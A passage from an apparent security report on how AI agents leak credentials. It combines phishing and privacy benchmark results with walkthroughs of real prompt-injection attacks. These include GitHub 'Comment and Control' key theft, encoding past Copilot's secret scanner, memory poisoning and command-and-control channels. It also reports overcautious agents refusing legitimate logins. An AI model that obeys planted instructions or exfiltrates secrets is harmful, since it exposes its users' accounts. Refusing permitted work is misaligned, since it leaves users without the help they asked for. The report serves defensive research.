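By the same formula, at $5 a target and a success rate of about one in twelve, a break-in has to be worth more than roughly $50 to cover the tokens alone. In the invented mass attack, each secret cost $6. Tailoring of this kind could therefore be profitable if it gave access to a shop's payment system, but not if it yielded a single key that sells for $20. Cheaper models would lower that threshold. It is unclear whether this campaign made any money, because Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker had taken.

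AI can also take over some of the work that follows a break-in. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025) reports that one criminal had Claude Code read victims' stolen financial records, choose ransom amounts and write a separate note for each victim. Carlini and colleagues had predicted something very close to this a few months earlier.

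Attackers may still need people to collect the money. In The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), the head of the security company Sygnia says an American firm agreed to pay a ransom, but the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. This is a single anecdote from a company that sells help to victims.

The same article, based on a Reuters survey of 16 companies, reports that most saw sharp rises in break-ins in October 2026. Sophos and Huntress saw no rise in incidents from the year before. Rapid7's count rose 41%, but the increase was in lower-level intrusions, and severe incidents stayed level. If compromising one target deeply had become as easy as compromising many superficially, severe incidents should have risen as well, though one company's clients are a small sample.

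Spies gain less than criminals from attacking many targets. The risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) project more attacks overall as criminals take up AI, but fewer by the most capable espionage groups. The change that matters to a small business is the rise in attacks for money. Being too small to be worth a day of an attacker's attention is poor protection once that day costs $5.

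## Controlled tests of whether agents give up secrets

The profit from a mass attack on agents depends heavily on p, the chance that a given agent yields a usable secret. Researchers can measure part of p in a laboratory by setting the task, planting a fake secret, staging the attack and recording where the secret goes.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents given passwords would type them into the wrong website. These attacks are phishing, which also works on people. The fake page is presented as the bank's, with no instructions to ignore the user, and the agent has to notice that it's fake.

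### Fifteen invented services

Ahmed and colleagues invented 15 online services, among them banks, shops and health portals. Each agent had fake account details for them, including passwords and identity, financial and medical records. It could open pages and submit forms inside a closed simulator. The simulator logged every submission, so the scoring didn't rely on what the agent reported doing.

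In the directed setting, the user gives the agent a web address and asks it to sign in. Half of the 512 cases lead to the real service and half to a phishing page. In the autonomous setting, the user only asks the agent to sort an inbox, which contains one message asking the recipient to sign in among unrelated ones. Half of these 256 cases are phishing.

Every phishing page has one of eight flaws, or cues. The address may be misspelt, have the wrong ending, contain look-alike characters, consist only of numbers, or put the service's name in front of an unrelated domain. The page may carry another service's branding or open with a certificate warning. Or the address may be correct but use unencrypted HTTP.

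The leak rate is the share of phishing cases in which the agent submits any of the account details. A useless agent that never logged in anywhere would have a leak rate of zero, so the study also measured false refusal, the share of genuine cases in which the agent submits no form.

| Model | Leak rate, directed | False refusal, directed | Leak rate, autonomous | False refusal, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
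| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

All seven models leaked in both settings, so an agent can hand over a password even when nobody has asked it to log in. The bottom two are small models that anyone can download.

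### Fewer leaks, fewer logins

Opus 4.8 leaked credentials much less often in the autonomous setting than in the directed one, mostly because it logged in far less often. It leaked them in 80 of 256 phishing cases in the directed setting and in two or three of 128 in the autonomous setting. When the login was genuine, it refused 17 of 256 in the directed setting and left 113 of 128 undone in the autonomous setting.

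The agent's judgement may also have improved a little. It made about one phishing login for every three genuine ones in the directed setting, and about one for every six or seven in the autonomous setting, though the second ratio is based on only a few leaks. Ahmed and colleagues also average the share of phishing cases without a leak and the share of genuine cases with a login. That average fell from 81.1% to 54.9%, close to the 50% that an agent would score if it never logged in.

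Whether an 88.3% refusal rate is bad depends on what the user wanted. Someone who asks for help sorting email may not want the agent to sign in to the bank. An agent that leaves the bank's message for its user gets the same score as one that overlooks it.

The user's wording also affects how often models leak secrets. When the user told GPT-5-mini to check the site first, its directed leak rate fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but its false refusal rate rose from zero to 46.9%. Surprisingly, six of the seven models leaked less when the user claimed to be in a hurry, perhaps because urgent requests resemble phishing more closely.

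Better information can reduce both leaks and false refusals. When Opus 4.8 was given the service's official domain and told to compare it with the address, it leaked in 12.0% of directed phishing cases instead of 46.9%, and its false refusals fell from 18.8% to zero.

### The cue that misled models most

Plain HTTP fooled the models most often. In the directed setting, all seven leaked in more than 80% of the HTTP cases, and HTTP was the worst cue for six of them. The agents checked the site's name but ignored the missing encryption. Giving them the official domain to compare didn't help much in these cases, because the name matched. Each cue makes up an eighth of the phishing cases, so an agent that failed every HTTP case and passed all the others would have a leak rate of 12.5%. With the official domain, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had leak rates of 12.0% and 12.5%.

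An opportunistic attacker would have trouble using this weakness, though, because the page is at the genuine address and they would have to intercept the traffic, for instance on a shared wireless network. Without the HTTP cases, the directed leak rate would be about 23% for Opus 4.8 and 10% for Sonnet 5.

An address with the wrong ending is a more worrying cue, because anyone can register one cheaply. Such addresses fooled Opus 4.8 in 43.8% of cases, and bare numeric addresses fooled it in 34.4%. The model did better with misspelled addresses and certificate warnings, failing in 9.4% of cases for each. Qwen3.5-9B leaked secrets in more than half of the cases for every cue.

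Some of the fake sites followed the login page with a second page that asked for identity and financial details, and agents that had logged in filled that in too.

### Getting the job done anyway

A phishing email may concern a real bill that still needs paying. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran a third set of tests in which the agent could ignore the bad link and find the real site from a saved address or from the sender of an older email. A case counts as a recovery only if the correct password reaches the real site and nothing reaches the fake one.

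Recovery was rare. GPT-5-mini did best, recovering in 27.7% of 672 cases. It leaked the password in another 10.4% and did neither in the rest. It recovered in 38.1% of cases when it had a saved address and 17.3% when it had to work from an old email. Qwen3.5-9B sometimes both leaked and recovered, and in 23 runs it gave the password to the phishing site before signing in to the real one.

Opus 4.8 neither leaked secrets nor recovered in any of the 768 cases. It referred the matter to its user in 722 cases and ignored it in 46. Many people would accept that result, but the bill would still be unpaid.

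### What the final answer leaves out

An agent writes more than its final answer. It also writes memory files, logs and the values it passes to tools, known as tool arguments, and it may send messages to other agents. Suppose the shop's developer has a filter that checks the agent's last message for passwords. The message "The sales report is working again" would pass, even if the agent had sent the database password to an outside debugging service ten minutes earlier.

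*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested how often agents leak sensitive details, using 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. Each task came with a file that typically held 29 sensitive details, of which the agents needed about three. One agent passed work to another, and any unneeded detail that appeared anywhere counted as a leak. The tests covered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

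Unneeded details appeared in 27.2% of final answers, 46.7% of memory records and 68.8% of messages between agents. In 41.7% of all runs, the final answer was clean but something had leaked on the way. (The paper's abstract calls this 41.7% of violations, which understates it. Of the runs that leaked at all, about 60% had a clean final answer.)

The attacks in the test made almost no difference. Messages between agents leaked secrets in 69.3% of runs without an attacker and 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks, because the agents mostly passed on everything they had. A filter on the final answer can't stop leaks between agents. In a smaller comparison, one such filter cut leaks in answers from 48% to 1% but left leaks between agents at 31%.

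El Yagoubi and colleagues checked tool arguments and logs on a smaller sample of 100 tasks per model. Depending on the model, agents sent unneeded details to outside tools in 62% to 86% of tasks. Logs exposed such details more often because they also held the model's reasoning. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the details reached tools in 74% of tasks and logs in 85%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, attribute 73.5% of the credential leaks they found in skills to debugging output, which is also how the sales-report task could expose an API key.

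Other tests found this oversharing in everyday tasks. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks about the weather near her oncologist. The weather service needs only a city name, but the agent sends the name and full address of a cancer hospital. Across the paper's 20 everyday tasks, 81% to 88% of tool calls included sensitive information that the tool didn't need. Explicit privacy instructions reduced this to 36% for GPT-4o but only to 76% for Llama 3.3. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes a case where the oversharing starts with the tool. A user wants to email an auditor one payment date, but the tool that reads the file returns the whole financial record.

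These rates are high, but they measure oversharing, which is less serious than theft. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish it from a breach, in which data reaches somebody who shouldn't have it. Their numbers also don't transfer directly to credentials. They report that 82% of the leaks they classified were paraphrases, such as a mention of diabetes treatment in place of the diagnosis code. A thief could use a diagnosis paraphrased this way but would need the exact text of an API key.

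### Private data in reasoning traces

Many models write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text before an answer or action. Users often don't see it, and models tend to write as if it were private. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models an invented person's profile and asked whether to share a detail, such as the person's age when booking a restaurant. They told the models to use placeholders for private details in their reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used placeholders in about 1% of traces or fewer, and private data appeared in 19% to 78% of traces.

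The model seems to leak details mainly because it recalls them in order to think about them, which it did in about three quarters of the leaking traces that the researchers examined by hand. For example, when asked whether to give out the user's age, it wrote down the age and then considered the question.

When the researchers forced three models to reason for six times as long, the models withheld private data from their answers more often, by about 10 percentage points, but included it in their reasoning traces more often, by about 12 points. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports a similar result for agents that combine several tools. Switching on reasoning lowered leakage in the final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some leaks appeared only in the trace.

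Green and colleagues tested only models with open weights because many commercial providers don't reveal the raw reasoning trace. Hiding the trace makes it harder for an outsider to read, but the reasoning can still appear in the answer. In their tests, this happened by accident 5.55% of the time. A simple planted instruction to repeat the reasoning exposed extra private data in 24.7% of cases.

Models still repeated protected data in their reasoning in November 2026. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models fake records of several people and instructions to show each person only their own. Protected data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model. In one example, the model copied another patient's social security number into its reasoning, wrote that it should refuse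 politely, and then refused. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning had no significant effect. Otroshi Shahreza counts such cases as exposure because some interfaces display the reasoning, logs may keep it, and some services feed it back into the next turn of the conversation.

The size of the effect depends on how researchers prompt the models. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average leakage across six models from 52.3% to 86.3%. But its prompts asked for the private data outright, and the step-by-step version told the models to print their steps, so we can infer little about how often models reveal private data when nobody asks for it.

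None of these studies of reasoning traces focused on passwords or keys. The recall that Green and colleagues describe would presumably also affect any that the model can see, but a software key that never enters the model's context can't appear in its reasoning.

### From one attempt to many

A low leak rate may give little comfort to somebody whose agent faces many attacks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is

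1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1.8% leak rate in the autonomous setting, Opus 4.8 has a 98.2% chance of resisting one phishing email. Its chance of resisting 50 is 0.982^50, or about 40%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 60%. After 100 emails, the chance of a leak rises to 84%.

Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help you predict the next. That is a strong assumption for a language model, which may respond the same way each time it reads the same email. Ahmed and colleagues ran their tests three times, and the directed leak rate for Opus 4.8 was the same each time. Different cases could have leaked in each run and added up to the same total, but the same ones probably leaked each time. If the email alone determined the result, the chance of a leak would still be 1.8% after sending one email 50 times.

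Differences between targets matter too. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time on half of all agents and never works on the other half. The average success rate is 10%, so the formula gives an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The true chance for a randomly chosen agent is 49%, because the attack never works on half of them.

Tests that repeat their attacks show the same pattern, although they measure whether planted instructions take control of the agent, not whether it reveals a secret. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for two models on one benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an older model facing stronger attacks, and VentureBeat reports on Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

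| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten or fifteen attempts but badly wrong for a hundred. Repeated attempts still clearly help attackers. Against Opus 4.8, attackers succeeded 11 times as often with 15 attempts as with one.

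A large number of leaks may come from a small number of mistakes. In the tests for *PRISM* (2026), several agents shared one running text and had access to a repository containing 40 API keys, tokens and other credentials. Once an agent wrote a key into the shared text, later agents could repeat it. Each of the 2,000 tasks targeted at most three secrets, but the researchers counted secrets appearing 30,900 times.

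If an attacker sends one email to each of 1,000 agents and the leak rate is 1.8%, the expected number of leaks is 18, whether or not the agents leak independently of each other. But if the agents all run on the same model, the actual number could be close to zero for one email and several hundred for another.

### From the laboratory to a real inbox

Ahmed and colleagues made half of their test cases phishing emails so that they would have enough to measure. Their test doesn't measure how often a real agent receives one. At a leak rate of 1.8%, an agent that receives one phishing email a day would leak six or seven times a year, while one that receives one a year would leak about once in 55 years.

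The researchers also chose the secrets, giving their agents passwords they could type into a web page. The shop's agent reaches Slack with a token, so for that account it may have no password to give a phishing site. Another agent might hold the keys to a company's entire cloud account, and a leak from it would do much more damage than one from the shop's agent, even if both leaked secrets at the same rate.

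Real attackers would also keep whatever works. Ahmed and colleagues used their eight cues equally often, but a criminal who noticed that wrong endings succeed more often than misspellings would stop using misspellings. A small change in approach can make a large difference. The larger version of Apertus, a Swiss open model, would have looked safe in a test that used only direct requests, because it revealed someone else's details just 4% of the time when Otroshi Shahreza asked for them directly. When he supplied a wrong detail and asked the model to correct it, the rate was 95%.

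The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5, which is newer than any Opus model in the phishing tests, failed in all 129 browser scenarios. Those scenarios used planted instructions, so they don't show whether Opus 5 would also spot a login page whose address has the wrong ending. Results for the same model can also vary with the task. VentureBeat reports that 78.6% of attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts on a graphical interface, while all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment.

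## Demonstrated attacks on agents in use

Laboratory tests measure how often agents fail, mostly on invented services. Security researchers also attack products that people already use, usually with their own test accounts and secrets. A successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible in one configuration. But it typically involves a few agents and a researcher who could keep trying until something worked, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against other people's agents or how many it could reach. The vendor's fix may stop only the version of the attack that the researcher reported.

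Some of these attacks are over once a secret has leaked. Others leave the attacker in control of the agent.

### Stealing keys through GitHub

GitHub is a website where developers store code and discuss changes to it. On a public project, strangers can usually propose a change, called a pull request, or report a problem, called an issue. The project's owners can use a service called GitHub Actions to run programs automatically when either one arrives, and some use it to run agents that review pull requests or answer issues.

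The security researcher Aonan Guan found that a stranger could get such agents to publish their own secrets. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, named the attack "Comment and Control", a pun on command and control. Suppose the online shop keeps its website's code in a public repository, where an agent reviews every pull request. The attack would go like this:

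1. The shop's developer gives GitHub the agent's API key, and GitHub passes it to the agent as an environment variable whenever a review starts.
2. A stranger opens a pull request and writes instructions for the agent in its title.
3. GitHub starts the agent automatically, and the agent's software copies the title into the prompt.
4. The agent follows the instructions and lists the programs running on its machine along with their environment variables, including the key.
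5. The agent posts the list as part of its review, and the stranger reads it there.

Nobody at the shop has to click on anything. The attacker needs no server, because the instructions arrive and the secrets leave through GitHub. A firewall that blocks unfamiliar websites wouldn't help, since the agent is supposed to write to GitHub. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, for The Register, that the attacker can afterwards change the pull request's title to something dull, close the request and delete the agent's message. The secrets also end up in the job's log, which Guan says people rarely check.

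Guan first did this to Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws in proposed changes. The tool put the title of the proposed change into the prompt unaltered and didn't limit which commands the agent could run. He then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on Google's Gemini CLI Action, which answers issues. Text from outsiders came last in that agent's prompt, so they added a fake section there labeled as trusted content. Gemini then posted its own API key in a public comment.

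By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from a stranger's copy of the repository, so the first attack works only if the owner has changed this setting. Guan says repositories with the changed setting exist but doesn't estimate how many. The restriction doesn't apply to the attack on Gemini, which came through an issue.

Each attack controlled one agent for the length of one job, though the stolen API key stays useful afterwards.

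### Three extra defences on Copilot

GitHub's Copilot agent takes an issue and writes code to resolve it. GitHub added three protections against theft: a filter that removes secrets from the environment of any command the agent runs, a scanner that checks the agent's changes for secrets before the changes are published, and a firewall that blocks connections to most other sites.

Guan got past the filter, the scanner and the firewall. The filter removed secrets only from the command's own environment, but the command could still read them from the environments of other programs on the machine, including an MCP server. The scanner looked for the characters that GitHub's tokens normally begin with, so encoding the text hid them. The firewall had to let the agent write to GitHub, so Copilot was able to publish a 158-kilobyte file in a pull request. Guan decoded the file and found four credentials.

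This attack requires a victim to assign a GitHub issue to Copilot. Guan wrote an issue with a harmless visible request and hid the real instructions in text that the agent reads but GitHub doesn't display on the ordinary page.

The attack still depended on the model following the hidden text, but the three protections failed because of ordinary engineering flaws. GitHub could fix each one without making the model harder to fool.

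### Whether users should have been told

All three companies paid Guan and his colleagues for their reports.

| Product | Payment | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, blocked the command he had used and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report |
| GitHub Copilot agent | $500 | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and called the problem a limitation of the design |

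By April 2026, none of the companies had published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, the public catalogue number people use to look up a software flaw and check whether they are affected. Guan told Lyons that some users have set their projects to keep using a vulnerable version and may never learn that it is vulnerable. The companies did not answer her questions.

Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and GitHub described the exposure as a known consequence of how Copilot runs. These replies suggest the companies might defend themselves by arguing that the products worked as designed and that owners shouldn't let them read text from strangers. Anthropic's documentation now advises using the tool only on trusted pull requests and having a person approve outside contributions before the agent sees them.

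Guan has the better argument, at least about Anthropic. The company rated the flaw critical and changed the software, so people using an older version are missing a fix. A warning in the documentation mostly reaches people setting the tool up for the first time.

An advisory that only told people to upgrade wouldn't have protected them much, though, because, as Guan points out, blocking one command left another way to read the same information. He recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of the ones it may not, and withholding any secret it doesn't need. For example, an agent that summarises issues doesn't need a token that allows changes to the code.

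### The vendors' own repositories

Four months later, researchers from the security company Novee presented attacks on the coding agents in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own GitHub repositories. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the agents were running with default settings. A single GitHub issue led Claude Code to run the attacker's code, which could then read files and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic. Novee also got around Gemini CLI's limits on commands and stole credentials from it. Google rated that flaw 10 out of 10 for severity.

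These attacks answer one objection to Guan's work, that a researcher can always find a badly configured repository. If the vendors' own default settings were unsafe, anyone who copied them could have the same problem. Underhill doesn't say how many other projects did.

The attacks are less informative about whether the earlier fixes held, because they took different routes through the software and Novee may have found some of them before Guan published. Anthropic released several patches while Novee's report was open, which suggests that the first was not enough, and this time it also assigned a CVE. Google changed what Gemini CLI trusts when no person is there to approve its actions, a broader change than blocking a particular command.

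### Tokens in a customer's support ticket

The same kind of theft can happen wherever an agent answers strangers in writing. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park imagines a company discovering that its own agent has posted every authentication token from its database in a customer's support thread. His employer, the security company TrendAI, built a simulated support system to test this scenario and reported the results in *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*.

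The attacker submitted a support ticket written like an internal procedure. The agent's account could read customers' tickets and a table of tokens and API keys in the same database. The agent used two database requests to read the table and copy its contents into the ticket's comments, where the attacker could see them.

The second request should have failed, because the agent was using an MCP server advertised as read-only. The server restricted the database to reading for each request. But the database accepted several commands in one request, so the first command could end the restriction and the next could write whatever the attacker wanted. The security company Datadog had made this flaw public in August 2025, when the server was already deprecated. A packaged copy stayed on the download site Docker Hub until early 2026, when Docker removed it after TrendAI complained.

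The packaged copy had over 100,000 downloads, which Park takes as a sign that many companies are exposed. The number is hard to interpret because such counts include repeated and automated downloads, and because a copy is dangerous in this way only if its owner has connected it to an agent that reads text from strangers and can reach something worth stealing. However, removing the package from Docker Hub did not affect copies that people were already running.

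The flaw may not even have been necessary. TrendAI's agent was supposed to reply to customers anyway, and an agent with a proper way of posting replies could put tokens in one. (TrendAI doesn't explain how the agent was meant to reply through a read-only connection.)

In Park's hypothetical scenario, the company had let a support agent read every customer's tokens. Denying the agent's account access to the table that held them would have prevented the theft, whether or not the ticket deceived the model. Park nevertheless says the company did everything right, and argues that conventional security controls don't help against such attacks. He is right that they raised no alarm here, because the ticket contained nothing a firewall would recognise as hostile and the logs showed the agent using its own account.

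TrendAI doesn't report how often the attack worked. In a related test, a ticket led an agent to encrypt customers' email addresses. The researchers went through seven versions of the text before it worked reliably, then reproduced the attack with six models, all from 2024 and 2025.

TrendAI's largest test used a simulated passport-checking system. The researchers had AI agents generate 200 different instructions to hide in passport images and tried each one on 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that revealed other customers' records, fully or in part, in response to at least one instruction. Such a model could still have resisted nearly every other attempt. Its users may still be at risk, because an attacker who can test 200 versions beforehand needs to send only the one that works.

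### A rigged game in the browser

AI browsers and browser extensions let an agent click and type on websites where the user is already logged in. In June 2026 the browser security company LayerX reported an attack that worked on all six products it tested: five browsers (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome.

In one attack, the user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, so the agent learns to answer that two plus two makes five. The last step is to open another page and copy some text from it. That page redirects to the user's private code repository, where the agent finds a username and password. It copies them into the puzzle and reports that it has won.

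LayerX thinks the wrong answers persuade the agent that it is in a fictional world where its safety rules don't apply. That could be true, but LayerX doesn't describe testing a page that asked for the same text without the game. The agents might have followed the page's instructions because the user had asked them to finish the puzzle. Training models to notice the fiction could help if the attack depends on it. Otherwise, defenders would do better to follow LayerX's other suggestion and have the browser ask the user before copying anything from a logged-in account.

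LayerX created the unencrypted text file containing the credentials for the test, and the attacker's page has to send the agent to where they are stored. A criminal targeting strangers wouldn't usually know the address of a private repository or whether it held a password. LayerX doesn't report how many times it ran the test on each product.

The vendors had heard about the problem months earlier, between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed it in Atlas. Anthropic's patch for its Chrome extension failed. Perplexity, which makes Comet, closed the report, and the makers of the other three browsers never replied. One fix in six is a poor result, but OpenAI's fix shows that a vendor can stop this version of the attack.

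### OpenClaw and a stolen chat account

People often control OpenClaw from their phones through a chat app such as Telegram. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes a test by Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses, in which an attacker had already taken over the owner's Telegram account. The owner had given the agent full access to a Mac, including its password store.

The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents often resist requests to send secrets, so the testers split the theft into steps that each looked safe. They asked the agent to display an access token on the computer's screen and keep it out of Telegram. The agent did so and praised their caution. They then reset the agent, so that it forgot what was on the screen, and asked it for a screenshot. The agent sent the screenshot, which showed the token, to Telegram.

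The agent was right to keep the token out of Telegram, but it could do so only while it remembered that the token was on the screen. The attacker could erase that memory because OpenClaw treats whoever controls the chat as its owner.

In another test, an agent sent a Gmail token when asked, then warned the user that the token was exposed and needed replacing. Other agents refused. One became so cautious that it wouldn't explain how it stored a session token until a tester pointed out that the method was public. Claude models often noticed a suspicious request and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. Kirk and Daly don't give success rates, so we can't tell from the published examples how typical the failures were.

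The worst leak happened without an attack, when the testers asked an agent to fill in an enquiry form on the website of a fictional pie business and it typed its passwords, API key and GitHub token into the email address field. The agent ran on a small model whose makers had deliberately removed the usual restrictions. Few companies would give real credentials to an agent running on such a model, but people who run OpenClaw at home can do so.

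In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, Kirk said that tricking an agent takes "long and slow" work. If so, the Telegram attack suits an attacker with a particular victim in mind better than an opportunistic one, who would also need to take over a chat account for every target. Using another AI agent to conduct the conversations might save the attacker much of that work, but Okta didn't test that.

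### Instructions that outlast a session

An attacker who steals a key gets only what the key gives access to. If the agent keeps following the attacker's instructions, it can also send the attacker whatever it works on later. For this to happen, the instructions have to remain in effect after the conversation in which the agent first read them.

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) demonstrates this on a travel-booking chatbot built with Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. When a conversation ends, the service has a model summarise it, saves the summary, and adds it to the agent's instructions when the user returns, so that people don't have to repeat their preferences.

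In the demonstration, the victim asks the chatbot to read a web page about national parks that contains hidden text. The chatbot answers normally because the hidden text is meant for the model that summarizes the conversation. That model receives the whole conversation, including the web page, between two markers that show where it begins and ends. The hidden text contains forged copies of these markers, which make part of the text look like instructions from outside the conversation. The model copies this part into the summary.

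Several days later, the victim returns to book a trip. The chatbot makes the booking and also sends the details to the attacker's server by including them in the address of a web page it requests. The victim sees only the confirmation. The planted text is now part of the agent's own instructions, so taking down the stranger's web page it came from would not remove it.

Unit 42 controlled one chatbot this way. The attack affected only one user because the service keeps each user's memory separate. Developers can set memories to last up to 365 days, but the demonstration covered only a few days.

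Unit 42 also built the chatbot with Amazon's filter for planted instructions switched off. Amazon replied that switching the filter on makes such attacks easy to prevent. Unit 42 agrees that the filter can stop this attack, but doesn't report testing the chatbot with the filter on. The demonstration therefore shows that memory can carry an attack from one session to the next, but not that the attack would work on a well-configured Bedrock agent.

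### Fetching new orders

The travel chatbot could only repeat one fixed instruction. An attacker who wants to change the instructions needs the agent to keep checking for new ones.

Johann Rehberger demonstrated remote control of ChatGPT in 2024. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes how he had ChatGPT open a GitHub issue that planted an instruction in its long-term memory. From then on, whenever the user started a new conversation, ChatGPT would open another GitHub issue and follow the instructions in it.

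Rehberger had to solve two problems. ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already visited, so going back to the same address would have returned the old orders. He got it to store a number in its memory, add one each time, and open the GitHub issue with that number. OpenAI also restricted which sites ChatGPT could open. It allowed GitHub, so ChatGPT could read orders there, but Rehberger couldn't see GitHub's records of ChatGPT's requests. To get data out, he found a permitted Microsoft storage service that lets customers view the requests made to their own accounts.

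His orders were harmless. One changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory, and another had ChatGPT draw a picture of the user based on false memories he had planted. He reported the attack to OpenAI in October 2024, and ChatGPT has changed a lot since.

His Agent Commander, the research tool from March 2026, applies the idea to agents that can control a computer. He got Kimi Claw to join when it analysed a malicious document, NanoClaw when it visited a malicious website, and OpenClaw when it received an email, without any action from its owner. One compromised OpenClaw agent opened its user's inbox when he told it to, took a screenshot and uploaded it to his server.

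OpenClaw's routine check can finish silently when there is nothing to report, and Embrace The Red notes that planted instructions could use this to keep the owner from seeing any messages. NanoClaw has no routine check, so the attack created a scheduled task instead.

How hard an agent was to take over depended partly on its model. NanoClaw didn't specify one, so the underlying software defaulted to a very old Claude model, which made the attack easy. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at recognising attacks, but Rehberger found reliable ways around it after some testing. He doesn't say how many attempts this took.

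In the same month, *Brainworm* (Turner, 2026) described a channel of this kind built by a second team. Turner added text to the memory file of a coding agent, such as Claude Code, that described how to register with a control server, check for tasks and carry them out. The agent did this with its own tools, without installing a program, and surveyed the local network when told to.

Brainworm started with more access than Rehberger's attacks because Turner put the text in the memory file himself. A real attacker would first need a way to write to that file. Brainworm was also easy to notice because the agent's registration and tasks appeared on the user's screen. Claude's safety training sometimes stopped the attack. Turner found a setting that hid the activity completely, but he left it out because he wanted to see what text alone could do.

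| Demonstration | Agents controlled | Time under control | Could the attacker send new orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's travel chatbot | One, for one user | Still active several days later | No |
| Embrace The Red's attack on ChatGPT | Number not given | Not given | Yes, at each new conversation |
| Embrace The Red's Agent Commander | Three products, total not given | Not given | Yes, every 30 minutes by default on OpenClaw |
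| Turner's Brainworm | Number not given | Not given | Yes, while a session was running |

These numbers are tiny next to the 394,000 computers that Lumma infected. A few agents are enough to prove that the channel works, but that does not show that an attacker could keep control of thousands for months. Their owners would change models, clear memories and occasionally read the files. Rehberger describes the behaviour over time of only some agents, including one that found his instructions and one that stopped obeying them.

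### From one agent to another

Planted text that copied itself could let an attacker reach agents he had never contacted. Brainworm doesn't spread, despite its name. Turner says he set out to demonstrate only persistence and command and control.

Novee's attack on OpenAI's Codex used a file called AGENTS.md, which Codex treats as instructions. OpenAI's repository ran Codex in several stages, and every stage could read and change the file. Text that an attacker got into it during one stage would therefore steer the agent in later stages too. According to Underhill, OpenAI responded by separating the stages and documenting the file as untrusted. Novee warned that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

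Turner raises the possibility, without testing it, that planted text could spread further if it got into a memory file that developers share with their code. Everyone who downloaded the project would then have the file, but Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI load it only after the user has chosen to trust the project. People routinely trust projects they have just decided to work on.

Isolating an agent doesn't necessarily stop an attack from spreading. Some owners have one agent read incoming email in a sealed-off environment and send summaries to a second agent with more access. This keeps the first agent away from the owner's files, but Embrace The Red points out that the summaries can carry the attacker's instructions to the second agent.

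Planted text could become a self-sustaining worm only if the growth factor in Matsuoka's calculation were above one. Measuring that factor would require counting how many others each compromised agent took over in a large group of agents that had different owners and permissions and exchanged ordinary messages. The factor can't be measured from the Codex attack because its stages are connected in a fixed sequence, so the text stops at the last stage even if it always reaches the next one before that.

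## Scans for exposed secrets, open agents and planted instructions

Researchers search public material, such as code on GitHub, skill marketplaces, servers that accept requests from anyone, and archived web pages, to learn how many secrets and agents are exposed and whether criminals are planting instructions for agents. These scans examine much more material than a laboratory test, but they count opportunities and attempts, not successful attacks, because a thief may never find an exposed key and an agent may never read a page that contains planted text.

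### Secrets in public code

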